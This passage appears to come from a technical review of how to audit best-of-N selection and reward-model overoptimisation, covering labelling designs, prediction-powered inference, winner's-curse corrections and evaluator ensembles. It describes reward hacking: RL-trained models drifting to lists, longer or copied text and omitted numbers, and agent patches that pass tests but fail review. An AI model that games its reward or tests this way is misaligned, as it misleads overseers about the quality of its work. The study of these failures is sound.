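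The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. This may make the AI agents look better or worse than they are. Maintainers could have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had already adopted them. The AI agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after feedback.

The tests give only two scores, pass and fail, so all passing patches tie for first. Drawing more patches raises the chance that at least one passes, but once one has passed, further draws change nothing. The result therefore plateaus well below the predicted value. It shows no sign of reversing, because failing patches were much worse than passing ones. In a small, non-random check of 31 failing patches covering 27 problems, maintainers found an acceptable patch for only one problem.

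More worryingly, the gap may grow as agents get better at passing tests. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test success, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the trend since then is unknown.

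An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of attempts at 18 software tasks, and that none of 15 patches reviewed by hand was ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about passing patches in general. Even if half of them were good enough, four random ones would all fail review about 6% of the time. The reasons for rejection are more informative than the count. Three of the four passing patches had the core function right, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. These faults were about as common among patches that had failed the tests, which suggests that passing indicated little about them.

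Failure rates are lower when labelers judge only whether a patch works. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool to flag test-passing patches that behaved differently from the official fix, then checked 30% of the flagged ones by hand. Of these, 28.6% were wrong, which led to an estimate that 11.0% of all test-passing patches are wrong. Flagging first reduces the number of labels needed, but the estimate is too low if many unflagged patches are also wrong. Half of the wrong patches found by hand would have passed even the projects' complete test suites.

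Another approach is to write stricter tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes the SWE-ABS project, whose stricter tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Stricter tests can also reject good patches. For 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests at first required details specific to the official fix, and the project revised or removed those tests before counting the rejected patches.

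*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 SWE-ABS verdicts on patches to Django, a Python web framework. Of the 60 patches that SWE-ABS's stricter tests had rejected, eight were correct, and of the 30 that had passed, three were wrong. If those error rates held for the whole set, the share of wrong patches would rise from 20% to about 25%, but three errors among 30 patches from one project are too few to make that estimate reliable.

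The estimates of 11% and 20% count patches that behave incorrectly, while the estimate of one half counts patches that maintainers reject, including working code that is hard to read or breaks their conventions. The three estimates are therefore compatible. The measured error rate among the top-scored outputs can change fivefold with the definition of the true value, so the auditor needs to choose that definition before anyone starts labelling.

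### Molecules that fool a docking program

Drug discovery offers a test at much larger N, where N is the number of molecules in a library and can exceed a billion. A docking program scores each molecule by estimating how well it would fit into a protein. Chemists then make a few of the best-scoring molecules and measure whether they are active, which is the label.

The evidence from broad samples is encouraging. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review of drug discovery for one family of proteins, describes how Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, then made and tested 549 from across the range of scores. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that proved active, fell almost steadily as the scores got worse. The best-scoring group did not fail unusually often.

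*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports the same pattern for β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Chemists docked 1.7 billion molecules and tested 1,521 of them, and the hit rate improved steadily with score. The overall hit rate was twice that of an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, but the earlier screen had tested only 44. When smaller samples were drawn from the 1,521, their hit rates became stable only once the samples contained several hundred molecules. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also found that hit rates rose with score, but its smaller comparison screen had tested only 34 molecules.

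A steady rise over a broad range can still hide a fault at the extreme top. Chemists who docked 1.3 billion molecules against another protein, the sigma-2 receptor, found that the program had misplaced hydrogen atoms (assigned the wrong tautomer) in more than 98% of the top 100. These errors almost vanished below the top 100,000, which is less than 0.01% of the library. If the program greatly overscores one molecule in a million, a library of a million contains about one such molecule, but a library of a billion contains about a thousand, more than enough to fill the top 100.

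*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) proposes rescoring the top molecules with different methods to find those whose docking scores are wrongly high. To test this, chemists used rescoring to flag suspicious molecules among 128 very high-scoring ones from an earlier β-lactamase screen, then made and tested all 128. Practical Fragments (2024), a blog on drug discovery, reports that none of the 39 suspicious molecules was active at the concentration tested, compared with 51 of the other 89.

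The overall hit rate of 40% would have looked good, although it combined one group with a hit rate of 57% and another in which no molecules worked. If the chemists had discarded the suspicious molecules instead of testing them, they could not have told whether rescoring removed bad molecules or good ones.

In docking, the equivalent of limiting N is choosing candidates from further down the ranking. In a simulation of large libraries where such errors filled the top 100, taking 20 molecules from each of five rank bands, from the top 100 down to the top million, reduced the errors' share of the selection from 100% to between 25% and 50%. This works because many lower-ranked molecules have nearly as good a chance of being active. If only the very highest-scored outputs were useful, picking lower ones would do more harm than good.

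## How many labels are needed, and where should they go?

If an auditor labels 200 answers chosen uniformly at random, about two of them will come from the top 1% of scores, and in 13% of such samples none will. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / h²

labels. For a 40% error rate and a margin of ten percentage points, that is about 92 labels, all from the top 1%. An auditor who labels uniformly would need about 9,200 to get that many. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

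Comparing two score bands takes more labels than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. An auditor needs about 95 labels in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% correct in one to 40% in the next, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 385 in each.

Severe faults take far fewer labels to find. If 45% of all answers are correct and the top-scored ones are no worse, six top-scored answers will all be wrong at most 3% of the time. Six labels can therefore be enough to suggest that the top-scored answers are worse than average.

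It takes far more labels to show that the highest-scored outputs have few errors than to show that they have many. If their error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n labeled outputs is (1 − p)^n. Finding no errors in 30 labeled outputs therefore rules out only error rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 labeled outputs with no errors.

### What uniform labels are worth

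Developers often have labels from an ordinary evaluation, spread evenly over the ranking. They can reuse these labels to estimate V(N), the expected true value of the best-of-N winner, by giving each one the weight w = N u^(N−1), where u is the answer's score quantile. This costs precision, because a few labels near the top carry most of the weight. Kish's effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

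(Σ w)² / Σ w²

The average weight is 1, so with n uniform labels the numerator is about n². The average squared weight is

∫₀¹ N² u^(2N−2) du = N² / (2N − 1)

and the denominator is about n times that. The effective sample size is therefore

n(2N − 1) / N²

or roughly 2n/N when N is large.

| N | What 1,000 uniform labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 4 | 438 |
| 16 | 121 |
| 64 | 31 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2 |

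The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that outcomes vary about as much at the top of the ranking as elsewhere. It still shows that a large general-purpose test set provides very little information about selection from 100 answers.

### Labelling where the winners come from

The simplest remedy is to run best-of-N selection and label the winners. Each label then has full weight, and the share of correct winners estimates V(N). With 100 winners from different questions, the standard error is at most five percentage points. But these labels apply to only one value of N and are almost no help in estimating average accuracy across all answers, which the auditor needs to calculate the tail excess.

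To find the best design, we divide the ranking into bands and, as in the audit, weight each band's average by W = b^N − a^N, the chance that the band supplies the winner. If outcomes in a band have standard deviation σ and the band gets n labels, it contributes W²σ²/n to the variance of the estimate. One more label there reduces the variance by about W²σ²/n². With a fixed total number of labels, the best allocation makes this reduction the same in every band, since otherwise moving a label to another band would lower the variance. The number of labels in each band should therefore be proportional to Wσ. As the bands get narrower, this becomes sampling each quantile u in proportion to N u^(N−1) · σ(u), its selection weight times the standard deviation of outcomes there.

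In the earlier worked example, 40% of answers were right in the bottom 80% of scores, 70% in the next 18% and 30% in the top 2%. The table compares different ways of allocating 300 labels across these three score ranges, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Bottom 80% | Next 18% | Top 2% | Error in V(64) | Error in the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the overall average | 243 | 51 | 6 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
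| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Best for V(64) | 0 | 82 | 218 | 2.6 | no estimate |

The best allocation for estimating the overall average is about the worst for the winners, while the equal split does reasonably well on both. Most of the difference comes from W, because σ varies little for right-or-wrong outcomes. It is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.3 when 90% are.

An auditor who samples the top more heavily can still recover the average over the whole pool by weighting each label by 1/q(u), where q(u) is the density with which the design samples quantile u:

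Σ (y / q(u)) / Σ (1 / q(u))

Here y is the labelled true value. An answer that the design was ten times less likely to pick counts ten times as much. This fails if the design almost never picks low-ranked answers, as when it labels only winners, because the rare low-ranked label gets an enormous weight. A mixture of half winners and half random answers avoids this problem. It keeps q(u) at or above half of each density, so the effective sample size is at least n/2 for both targets. At N = 100, 200 labels split this way give an effective sample size of at least 100 for V(N), compared with four if all 200 were uniform.

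Pinterest uses such weighting to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system picks items with a probability proportional to their views times a risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even the safest-looking items a chance of being picked. The score affects which items get labeled but never replaces a label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Raising the risk score to a higher power finds more violations per label but makes the weights more uneven. In simulations, this trade-off was manageable for powers between 0.5 and 2 and became much worse beyond that.

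Sampling by importance can save many labels when a few items matter most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses crowdworkers' labels to test how well short descriptions explain what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. Sampling by estimated importance needed roughly 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach about the same error.

### Stratified sampling and uneven quotas

Stratified sampling divides the pool into bands, called strata, and samples within each. For a pool average, each stratum's weight is its share a of the pool, and the estimate is Σ a·ȳ, where ȳ is the average label in the stratum. Neyman allocation sets each stratum's quota in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation. Its weakness is that the standard deviations are unknown before labelling, which makes it tempting to guess them from the proxy's own confidence.

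In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from each of these steps. They used three data sets of human preferences and 19 systems whose answers people had checked against cited evidence. Every item already had a human label, so they could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them under each sampling plan, and compare the resulting estimate with the average over all the labels.

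Without stratification by score, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and nearly three times as high for one of the 19 systems. Stratification gave no advantage when the scores were shuffled at random.

Uneven quotas were riskier. Liu and colleagues set them from the spread of outcomes that the automatic scores implied. Compared with quotas proportional to stratum size, these quotas reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 72% for one system. That system's top tenth of answers had scores close to 1, which implied that almost all were correct, so the rule cut the stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. Only 77% were correct, and the standard error for that stratum alone rose from about 7 points to 18.

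An overconfident proxy therefore takes labels away from the outputs that an audit of the top needs to check. Making the scores more extreme increased the squared error in 26 of 27 configurations, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20. Setting a minimum number of labels for the top band, regardless of the proxy's confidence, would guard against this.

A small pilot round of labels can replace the proxy's guess, but it can also bias the estimate. If a stratum's pilot labels happen to agree, the rule treats the stratum as uniform and assigns it few further labels, so the misleading pilot result keeps a large weight in the final average. For the 19 systems, this biased some estimates by up to 1.8 points, and nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only 75% to 91% of the time. An estimator that avoided the bias did worse on all 19 systems than proportional quotas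 without a pilot.

All these experiments estimated the average over the pool, so the gains don't carry over directly to the top-scored outputs. Ten equal strata are also far too coarse for heavy selection, since at N = 100 practically every winner comes from the top tenth. Strata that each supply a tenth of the winners would have boundaries at u = (k/10)^(1/N) for k = 1 to 9. At N = 100, the lowest stratum would cover the bottom 97.7% of answers and the highest only the top 0.1%.

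### Correcting cheap scores with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also uses the proxy's scores in the estimate itself. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula. With a score f for every output and a label Y for n of them, the estimate is

(average of f over all outputs) + (average of Y − f over the labelled ones)

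The first term is precise but biased, and the second uses the labels to estimate and remove the bias. The result is unbiased even if the proxy is very inaccurate, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the group being studied.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the score terms by a factor λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the proxy and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. At the best λ, the variance is that of the labels alone times

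1 − ρ² · K / (n + K)

where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels and K is the number of outputs with only a score. Merad and colleagues tested their software on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. A language-model judge flagged 65.5% of them as risky, compared with 52.5% for experts. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. With 100 expert labels and 468 conversations that had only the judge's verdict, the formula makes the labels worth about 140. The intervals had the right coverage despite the judge's 13-point bias, while intervals based on the judge alone almost always missed.

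An audit of the top depends on the correlation between proxy and labels among top-scored outputs, which is likely to be much lower than the correlation across all outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of PPI for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. With unlimited verdicts, the variance per label is the rate at which judge and labels disagree, minus the square of the judge's bias. Suppose the judge approves every top-scored answer but 40% of them are wrong. The variance is then 0.40 − 0.40² = 0.24, the same as for the labels alone, so using the judge does not reduce the number of labels needed.

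Plain PPI can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone. If half of the answers are right and the judge misjudges 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the variance per label is 0.60, compared with 0.25 for the labels alone. This also happens with some real judges. On one benchmark of answer correctness, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that with 100 labels, plain PPI had about three times the squared error of the labels alone. PPI++ improved on the labels alone, but only by about 5%.

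After stratification by score, a linear correction adds little. With ten strata, Liu and colleagues found that even the best possible linear correction, calculated with all the hidden labels, reduced squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. The effect of a correction fitted to the revealed labels ranged from a 2.5% improvement to a slight loss. Without score strata, corrections had reduced squared error on the preference data by 4% to 38%. The smaller gain makes sense because both methods use the scores, and once the outputs in a stratum have similar scores, the remaining differences explain little.

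The labels used to correct the score also have to come from the outputs it selects, because a correction estimated on random outputs is valid on average but can be badly wrong for the selected ones. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) describes a production system in which models score candidates before an auction. Calibration error rose four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, although the model hadn't changed, because earlier stages had selected which candidates reached the auction. A correction fitted just before the auction reduced the error by 60% to 71%. The paper concludes that only corrections fitted to the selected population remove selection bias.

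### Active testing

Active testing chooses which outputs to label one at a time, using a surrogate model that predicts where the losses are. The loss ℓ measures how wrong an output is, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. To estimate the average loss over a pool of K outputs from M labels, the method uses an estimator called LURE:

(1/M) Σ vₘ ℓₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (K − M)/(K − m) · (1/((K − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

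Here qₘ is the method's probability of picking the m-th output from those still unlabelled. If the choice is uniform, qₘ = 1/(K − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Outputs that the method was unlikely to pick get larger weights, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Ideally, the method would pick outputs in proportion to their loss, but the loss is unknown until someone labels the output, so the method uses the surrogate's prediction instead.

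The large weights make the estimate less precise when the surrogate is confidently wrong. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 doubtful answers, half of them wrong, and 9,000 "safe" answers that the surrogate rates as 99% likely to be correct. If the surrogate is right, 100 actively chosen labels estimate the overall error rate with a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 for random labels. If 20% of the safe answers are wrong, the standard error is 5.0 points for active testing and 4.2 for random labels. The active estimate remains unbiased, but each error among the safe answers gets seven times the weight of an error among the doubtful ones.

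Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a surrogate that needs little compute is usually good enough. They used a language model with a few worked examples in its prompt and never updated it. On text-classification tasks, active testing reduced the estimation error by 32% on average compared with random labels. It failed in one case, with the larger surrogate on film-review sentences, because many of the labels were wrong. Of the 45 sentences with the largest losses, 75% were mislabeled. Active testing worked again after Berrada and colleagues removed the sentences with large losses.

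Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine active testing with PPI. A second, cheap model predicts the loss of every output, and the method applies LURE to

ℓ − λ · (predicted loss − average predicted loss)

The subtracted part averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for a fixed λ. The remainder is the part of the loss that the surrogate didn't predict, and the method picks outputs in proportion to the expected size of that remainder. In 1,000 runs on each of four regression and two image-classification data sets, with up to 500 labels, the method had a lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE alone or a method that fills in missing labels with the surrogate's predictions, with two exceptions. The fill-in method sometimes did better with very few labels, and on one image data set the new method with λ = 1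 only matched random sampling. Random sampling beat LURE on both image data sets, probably because the surrogate tracked the losses poorly.

These experiments also estimate a pool average, but multiplying each output's loss by its selection weight N u^(N−1) before sampling lets the same method estimate V(N). The sampling then concentrates among the top-ranked outputs, even where the surrogate predicts no errors. Estimating losses for outputs that would rank above all those in the pool would still require extrapolation.

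### Selection bias in the audit itself

An auditor who checks many tasks and reports only the worst one repeats the mistake the audit is meant to detect. Suppose the top-scored answers have a true error rate of 30% on each of 20 tasks, and the auditor labels 30 of these answers per task. Each task's estimated error rate then has a standard error of 8.4 points, and the highest of the 20 estimates will average about 46%. The ordinary 95% confidence interval around that highest estimate will miss the true rate about 40% of the time. Trying several widths for the top band and reporting the one with the highest error rate has a similar effect, but a weaker one because the bands overlap.

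The best protection is to fix the tasks, the bands and the number of labels in advance, or to collect fresh labels for whatever looks worst. If neither is possible, the interval has to allow for the selection. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 20 tasks. The interval then extends 3.0 standard errors (25 points) either way instead of 1.96 (16 points). This is valid for any task the auditor picks, but the correction is the same whether or not the other tasks had a realistic chance of looking worst.

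The zoom correction, which Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, introduce, gives narrower intervals when the winner stands out:

1. Consider any possible set of true values for all the candidates. Draw an interval around each one, wide enough that all the estimates would fall inside together at least 95% of the time. Candidates well below the best get a wide interval, at least half their distance from it, so they use up almost none of the 5%.
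2. Keep every set of true values whose intervals contain the estimates actually observed.
3. Report the range of values that the selected candidate takes in the sets that remain.

The intervals cover all the candidates at once, so the result is valid whichever one wins. It can also allow for any dependence between the candidates' errors, which matters when several reward models score the same answers in an audit. An older approach, which conditions on which candidate won, usually requires normally distributed errors and can produce extremely wide intervals when several candidates are close.

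With 20 equally noisy tasks, however, the zoom correction helps only if the worst task's estimate is far from the others. If the other 19 tasks have the same estimate, the upper end of the worst task's interval becomes tighter than Bonferroni's at a gap of about six standard errors, but the lower end stays the same until the gap reaches about 12. With 30 labels per task, 12 standard errors would be 100 percentage points, so the correction does not tighten the lower end in an audit this small.

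An auditor may also want a single corrected estimate. *Valuing Winners* compares corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments, and none is best in every case. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and evaluates it on another, had the least bias when the treatments were similar. When one treatment was much better, the uncorrected estimate did best, because luck had little effect on which treatment was picked and so there was little to correct. Corrections also tend to make estimates noisier, sometimes so much that it is no longer clear whether the winner beats the existing option.

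Repeated checks are another form of selection. An auditor who tests for a fault after every new batch of labels and stops at the first significant result will eventually raise a false alarm. Merad and colleagues' software handles this with confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to be valid at all the checks together.

Treating related labels as independent makes any of these intervals too narrow. If an auditor labels m answers to each question and their true values have a correlation of r within a question, the effective number of labels is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With r = 0.81, as in Landesberg's data, ten labels on each of ten questions are as informative as about 12 independent labels, so labeling one answer to each of 100 questions is much better. The same correlation helps when comparing bands. If the auditor labels one top-scored and one lower-scored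 answer to the same question, the question's difficulty cancels out, and the comparison needs only about a fifth as many labels as it would with answers to different questions.

Hu and Tang's study of self-improvement loops shows how much fresh labels can correct. When the loops reused a few test items, their scores rose well above held-out accuracy. The problem also affected GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, when Hu and Tang restarted it from its own best program. With 16 validation items, its measured gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

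Hu and Tang then scored the loops' first and latest instructions on 64 items not used in the selection, which took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. The new scores removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is ordinary sampling noise. If two instructions give different results on a fifth of the items, the difference measured on 64 items has a standard error of about 5.6 points. That is as large as a typical gain, and reducing it to two points would take about 500 fresh items.

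## What does disagreement among evaluators reveal?

Collecting a few hundred expert labels can take weeks, but a second reward model can score the same outputs in minutes. Developers can use this speed to check one evaluator against others, where an evaluator is any automatic scorer, such as a reward model or a language model used as a judge. They select outputs with one evaluator and then score the selected outputs with several others. If an output scored highly because of an error peculiar to the first evaluator, the others will usually score it lower, so a drop in score or a wide spread among the evaluators' scores is a sign of error.

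Evaluators need a common scale before their scores can be compared. Training on pairs of answers determines only the difference between the two answers' scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for one question and fit the data equally well. Two models that rank every answer identically could then appear to disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

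### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text drawn from a common corpus. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries consistent with their source.

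The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more on the outputs that best-of-N selection picked. Two of these models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two with the same pretraining.

The table shows how much higher the winning summary scored on average than a random one, both under the model that picked it and under the other models. The percentages are shares of the gain under the model that picked it.

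| N | Model that picked the winner | Others, same pretraining | Others, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 (90%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 (89%) | 1.13 (76%) |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

The gap between the first and last columns grew from 0.15 at N = 2 to 0.53 at N = 64. Ordinary noise also widens this gap as N grows, so the growth alone isn't evidence that errors concentrate at the top. If two models' scores are jointly normal, the second model's score rises by a fixed share of the rise in the first's. Here that share stayed at 76%. For the two smaller sizes, and for all three sizes on the conversation task, the share fell by only two or three percentage points between N = 2 and the largest N. These results show plenty of error, but little sign that it concentrates among the highest-scored outputs, at least up to N = 64.

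The columns also show how much the choice of second evaluator matters. The shortfall was 11% for models with the same pretraining and 24% for models with different pretraining. Even 24% may be too low, because all the models learned from the same preference data. In the earlier example of two reward models with partly shared errors, the second model revealed only half of the first one's overstatement.

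Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to score outputs from models trained with reinforcement learning, and found that optimizing harder against the proxy could lower that score. When they trained a model to summarize Reddit posts using a single reward model of the smallest size, reducing the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.40 to −1.78. When they used the average of five reward models with different pretraining, the score fell only from −0.37 to −0.82. The reward models' rankings of sampled outputs also diverged during training, especially under a weak penalty and between models with different pretraining. Some of this divergence may be harmless, because outputs that become more alike are harder to rank consistently.

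### Failures that every model shared

Using an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, also improved best-of-N selection. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose among 64 summaries of a Reddit post, the larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared the same pretraining, and to 90.0% with five that had different pretraining.

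But Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the outputs of reinforcement learning that ensembles did not prevent:

- Replies in conversations turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether or not people had preferred them. After training, the figure was roughly 50% for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
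- They also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries trained for consistency with their source became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which makes a summary less likely to contradict its source but also less informative.

All five reward models in the ensemble favoured these changes, so disagreement among the models did not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by examining the outputs and comparing them with the preference data. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but poorly far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

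They also compared outputs using PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. PaLM 2 showed more reversals under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did. This suggests that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxy misses some of the proxy's errors.

### Why a gold-model test gave a better result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data.

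They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N selection up to N = 12,500, the gold score never fell with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the average when the labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single models when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

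In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing variance among their scores reduced overoptimization, but stopping it entirely also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which substantially reduced the gold score.

Disagreement worked as a warning in this experiment. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when a chatbot was trained on their average, but only about 20% when the training penalised variance. The chatbot trained on the average was moving towards answers on which the models disagreed, and penalising those answers kept the gold score higher.

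The two studies mostly differ in the errors they could detect. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, so models with different seeds probably fit much of this noise in different ways, and combining their scores removes some of it. People's mistakes are more systematic, so every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same ones. A gold-model test misses any mistake that the gold model shares.

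The optimisation methods differed too. Coste and colleagues had their clearest success with best-of-N selection, where Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped. All five shared failures appeared under reinforcement learning, which can produce answers that the original chatbot would almost never write. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during training.

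### Disagreement measures only the separate errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement detects some errors and misses others. In a simple version of their model, evaluator j gives an output the score

Sⱼ = V + c + uⱼ

where V is the true value, c is the shared error, and uⱼ is an error that only evaluator j makes. The errors average zero and are independent of each other, and the separate errors all have the same variance. The average of J evaluators then has an error with variance

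Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Averaging shrinks the separate errors but leaves the shared one untouched.

Disagreement on an output is the average squared distance between the evaluators' scores and their mean. V and c are part of every score, so they cancel when we subtract the mean. What remains depends only on the separate errors, and its expected value is

Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement therefore measures the part of the error that averaging reduces and contains no information about the part that averaging leaves behind.

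No statistic calculated from the scores alone can reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose they all give long answers an extra point. Long answers might really be better by one point, or the evaluators might share an error of one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is too. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any shared error that varies between answers. Only outside evidence, such as labels, or an extra assumption about the errors can distinguish the two cases.

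Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for training with a KL penalty. As an ensemble of independently trained reward models with bounded scores grows, the true value reached by optimising its average score approaches the value reached by optimising the expected score of a single training run. If that expected score is correct, the result approaches what optimising the true reward would achieve. If every run tends to overrate lists, a larger ensemble brings training closer to the optimum for a reward that overrates lists.

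### Four evaluators with different error correlations

The earlier formula for the effective number of related labels also applies to evaluators. If J evaluators have errors of equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

independent evaluators. This effective number can never exceed 1/r for positive r, however many evaluators are added.

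The table applies the formula to the running example, in which true values and each evaluator's errors are normally distributed with variance 1. It compares what happens when two groups of four evaluators each use their average score to pick the best of 100 answers.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of evaluators | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Error variance of the average score | 0.40 | 0.85 |
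| Overstatement at N = 100 | 0.85 | 1.57 |
| True value of the winner | 2.12 | 1.84 |

The evaluators in the group with r = 0.8 disagree only a quarter as much, but they overstate the value of their winners by nearly twice as much. With a single evaluator, the overstatement and the true value were both 1.77, so the three extra evaluators in this group help very little.

Calculating r requires labels because it is the correlation between the evaluators' errors. The correlation between their scores can't replace it, because accurate evaluators also give similar scores. In this example, the scores have correlations of 0.6 and 0.9, but the scores of two evaluators with small independent errors could also have a correlation of 0.9.

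Afrin and Shihab also bound the overstatement for sub-Gaussian errors, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the average score has no constant bias and its error has variance parameter v (the variance, for normal errors), the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log N). This gives 1.92 and 2.80 for the two groups above, so the bound is loose, but it shows that adding evaluators limits overstatement only as far as it reduces v.

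### An audit with four evaluators

Afrin and Shihab then measured these quantities for real reward models. They generated up to 32 answers per question with two small language models and treated a reward model from the Llama family as the ground truth. The four evaluators were two DeBERTa models, plus one model based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. Regret here is how much better the best available answer was than the selected one.

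| Model writing the answers | Evaluators | Effective number | Overstatement at N = 32 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They reduced the overstatement by 33% and 46% but the regret by only 10% and 16%. These comparisons are only descriptive, because the added evaluators may have been better than the first. The estimate of 1.5 is also uncertain, since any independent noise in the Llama model's scores looks like an error that all the other evaluators share.

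A second audit avoided both problems by using grade-school mathematics questions with exact answers and testing all 31 combinations of five evaluators. At N = 32, using all five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval: 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced overstatement. But choosing answers by the average of all five scores still gave a correct answer for only 10% of the 120 test questions, while perfect selection would have given one for about 37%. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest or penalising disagreement, selected clearly better answers than the plain average. The model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this result may not hold for stronger models.

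### Does disagreement track error in practice?

The algebra does not determine how much of real evaluators' error is separate and therefore visible as disagreement. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found early evidence that disagreement is a weak guide to error. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. In one experiment with 4,096 training comparisons, selecting those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most was no better than selecting at random.

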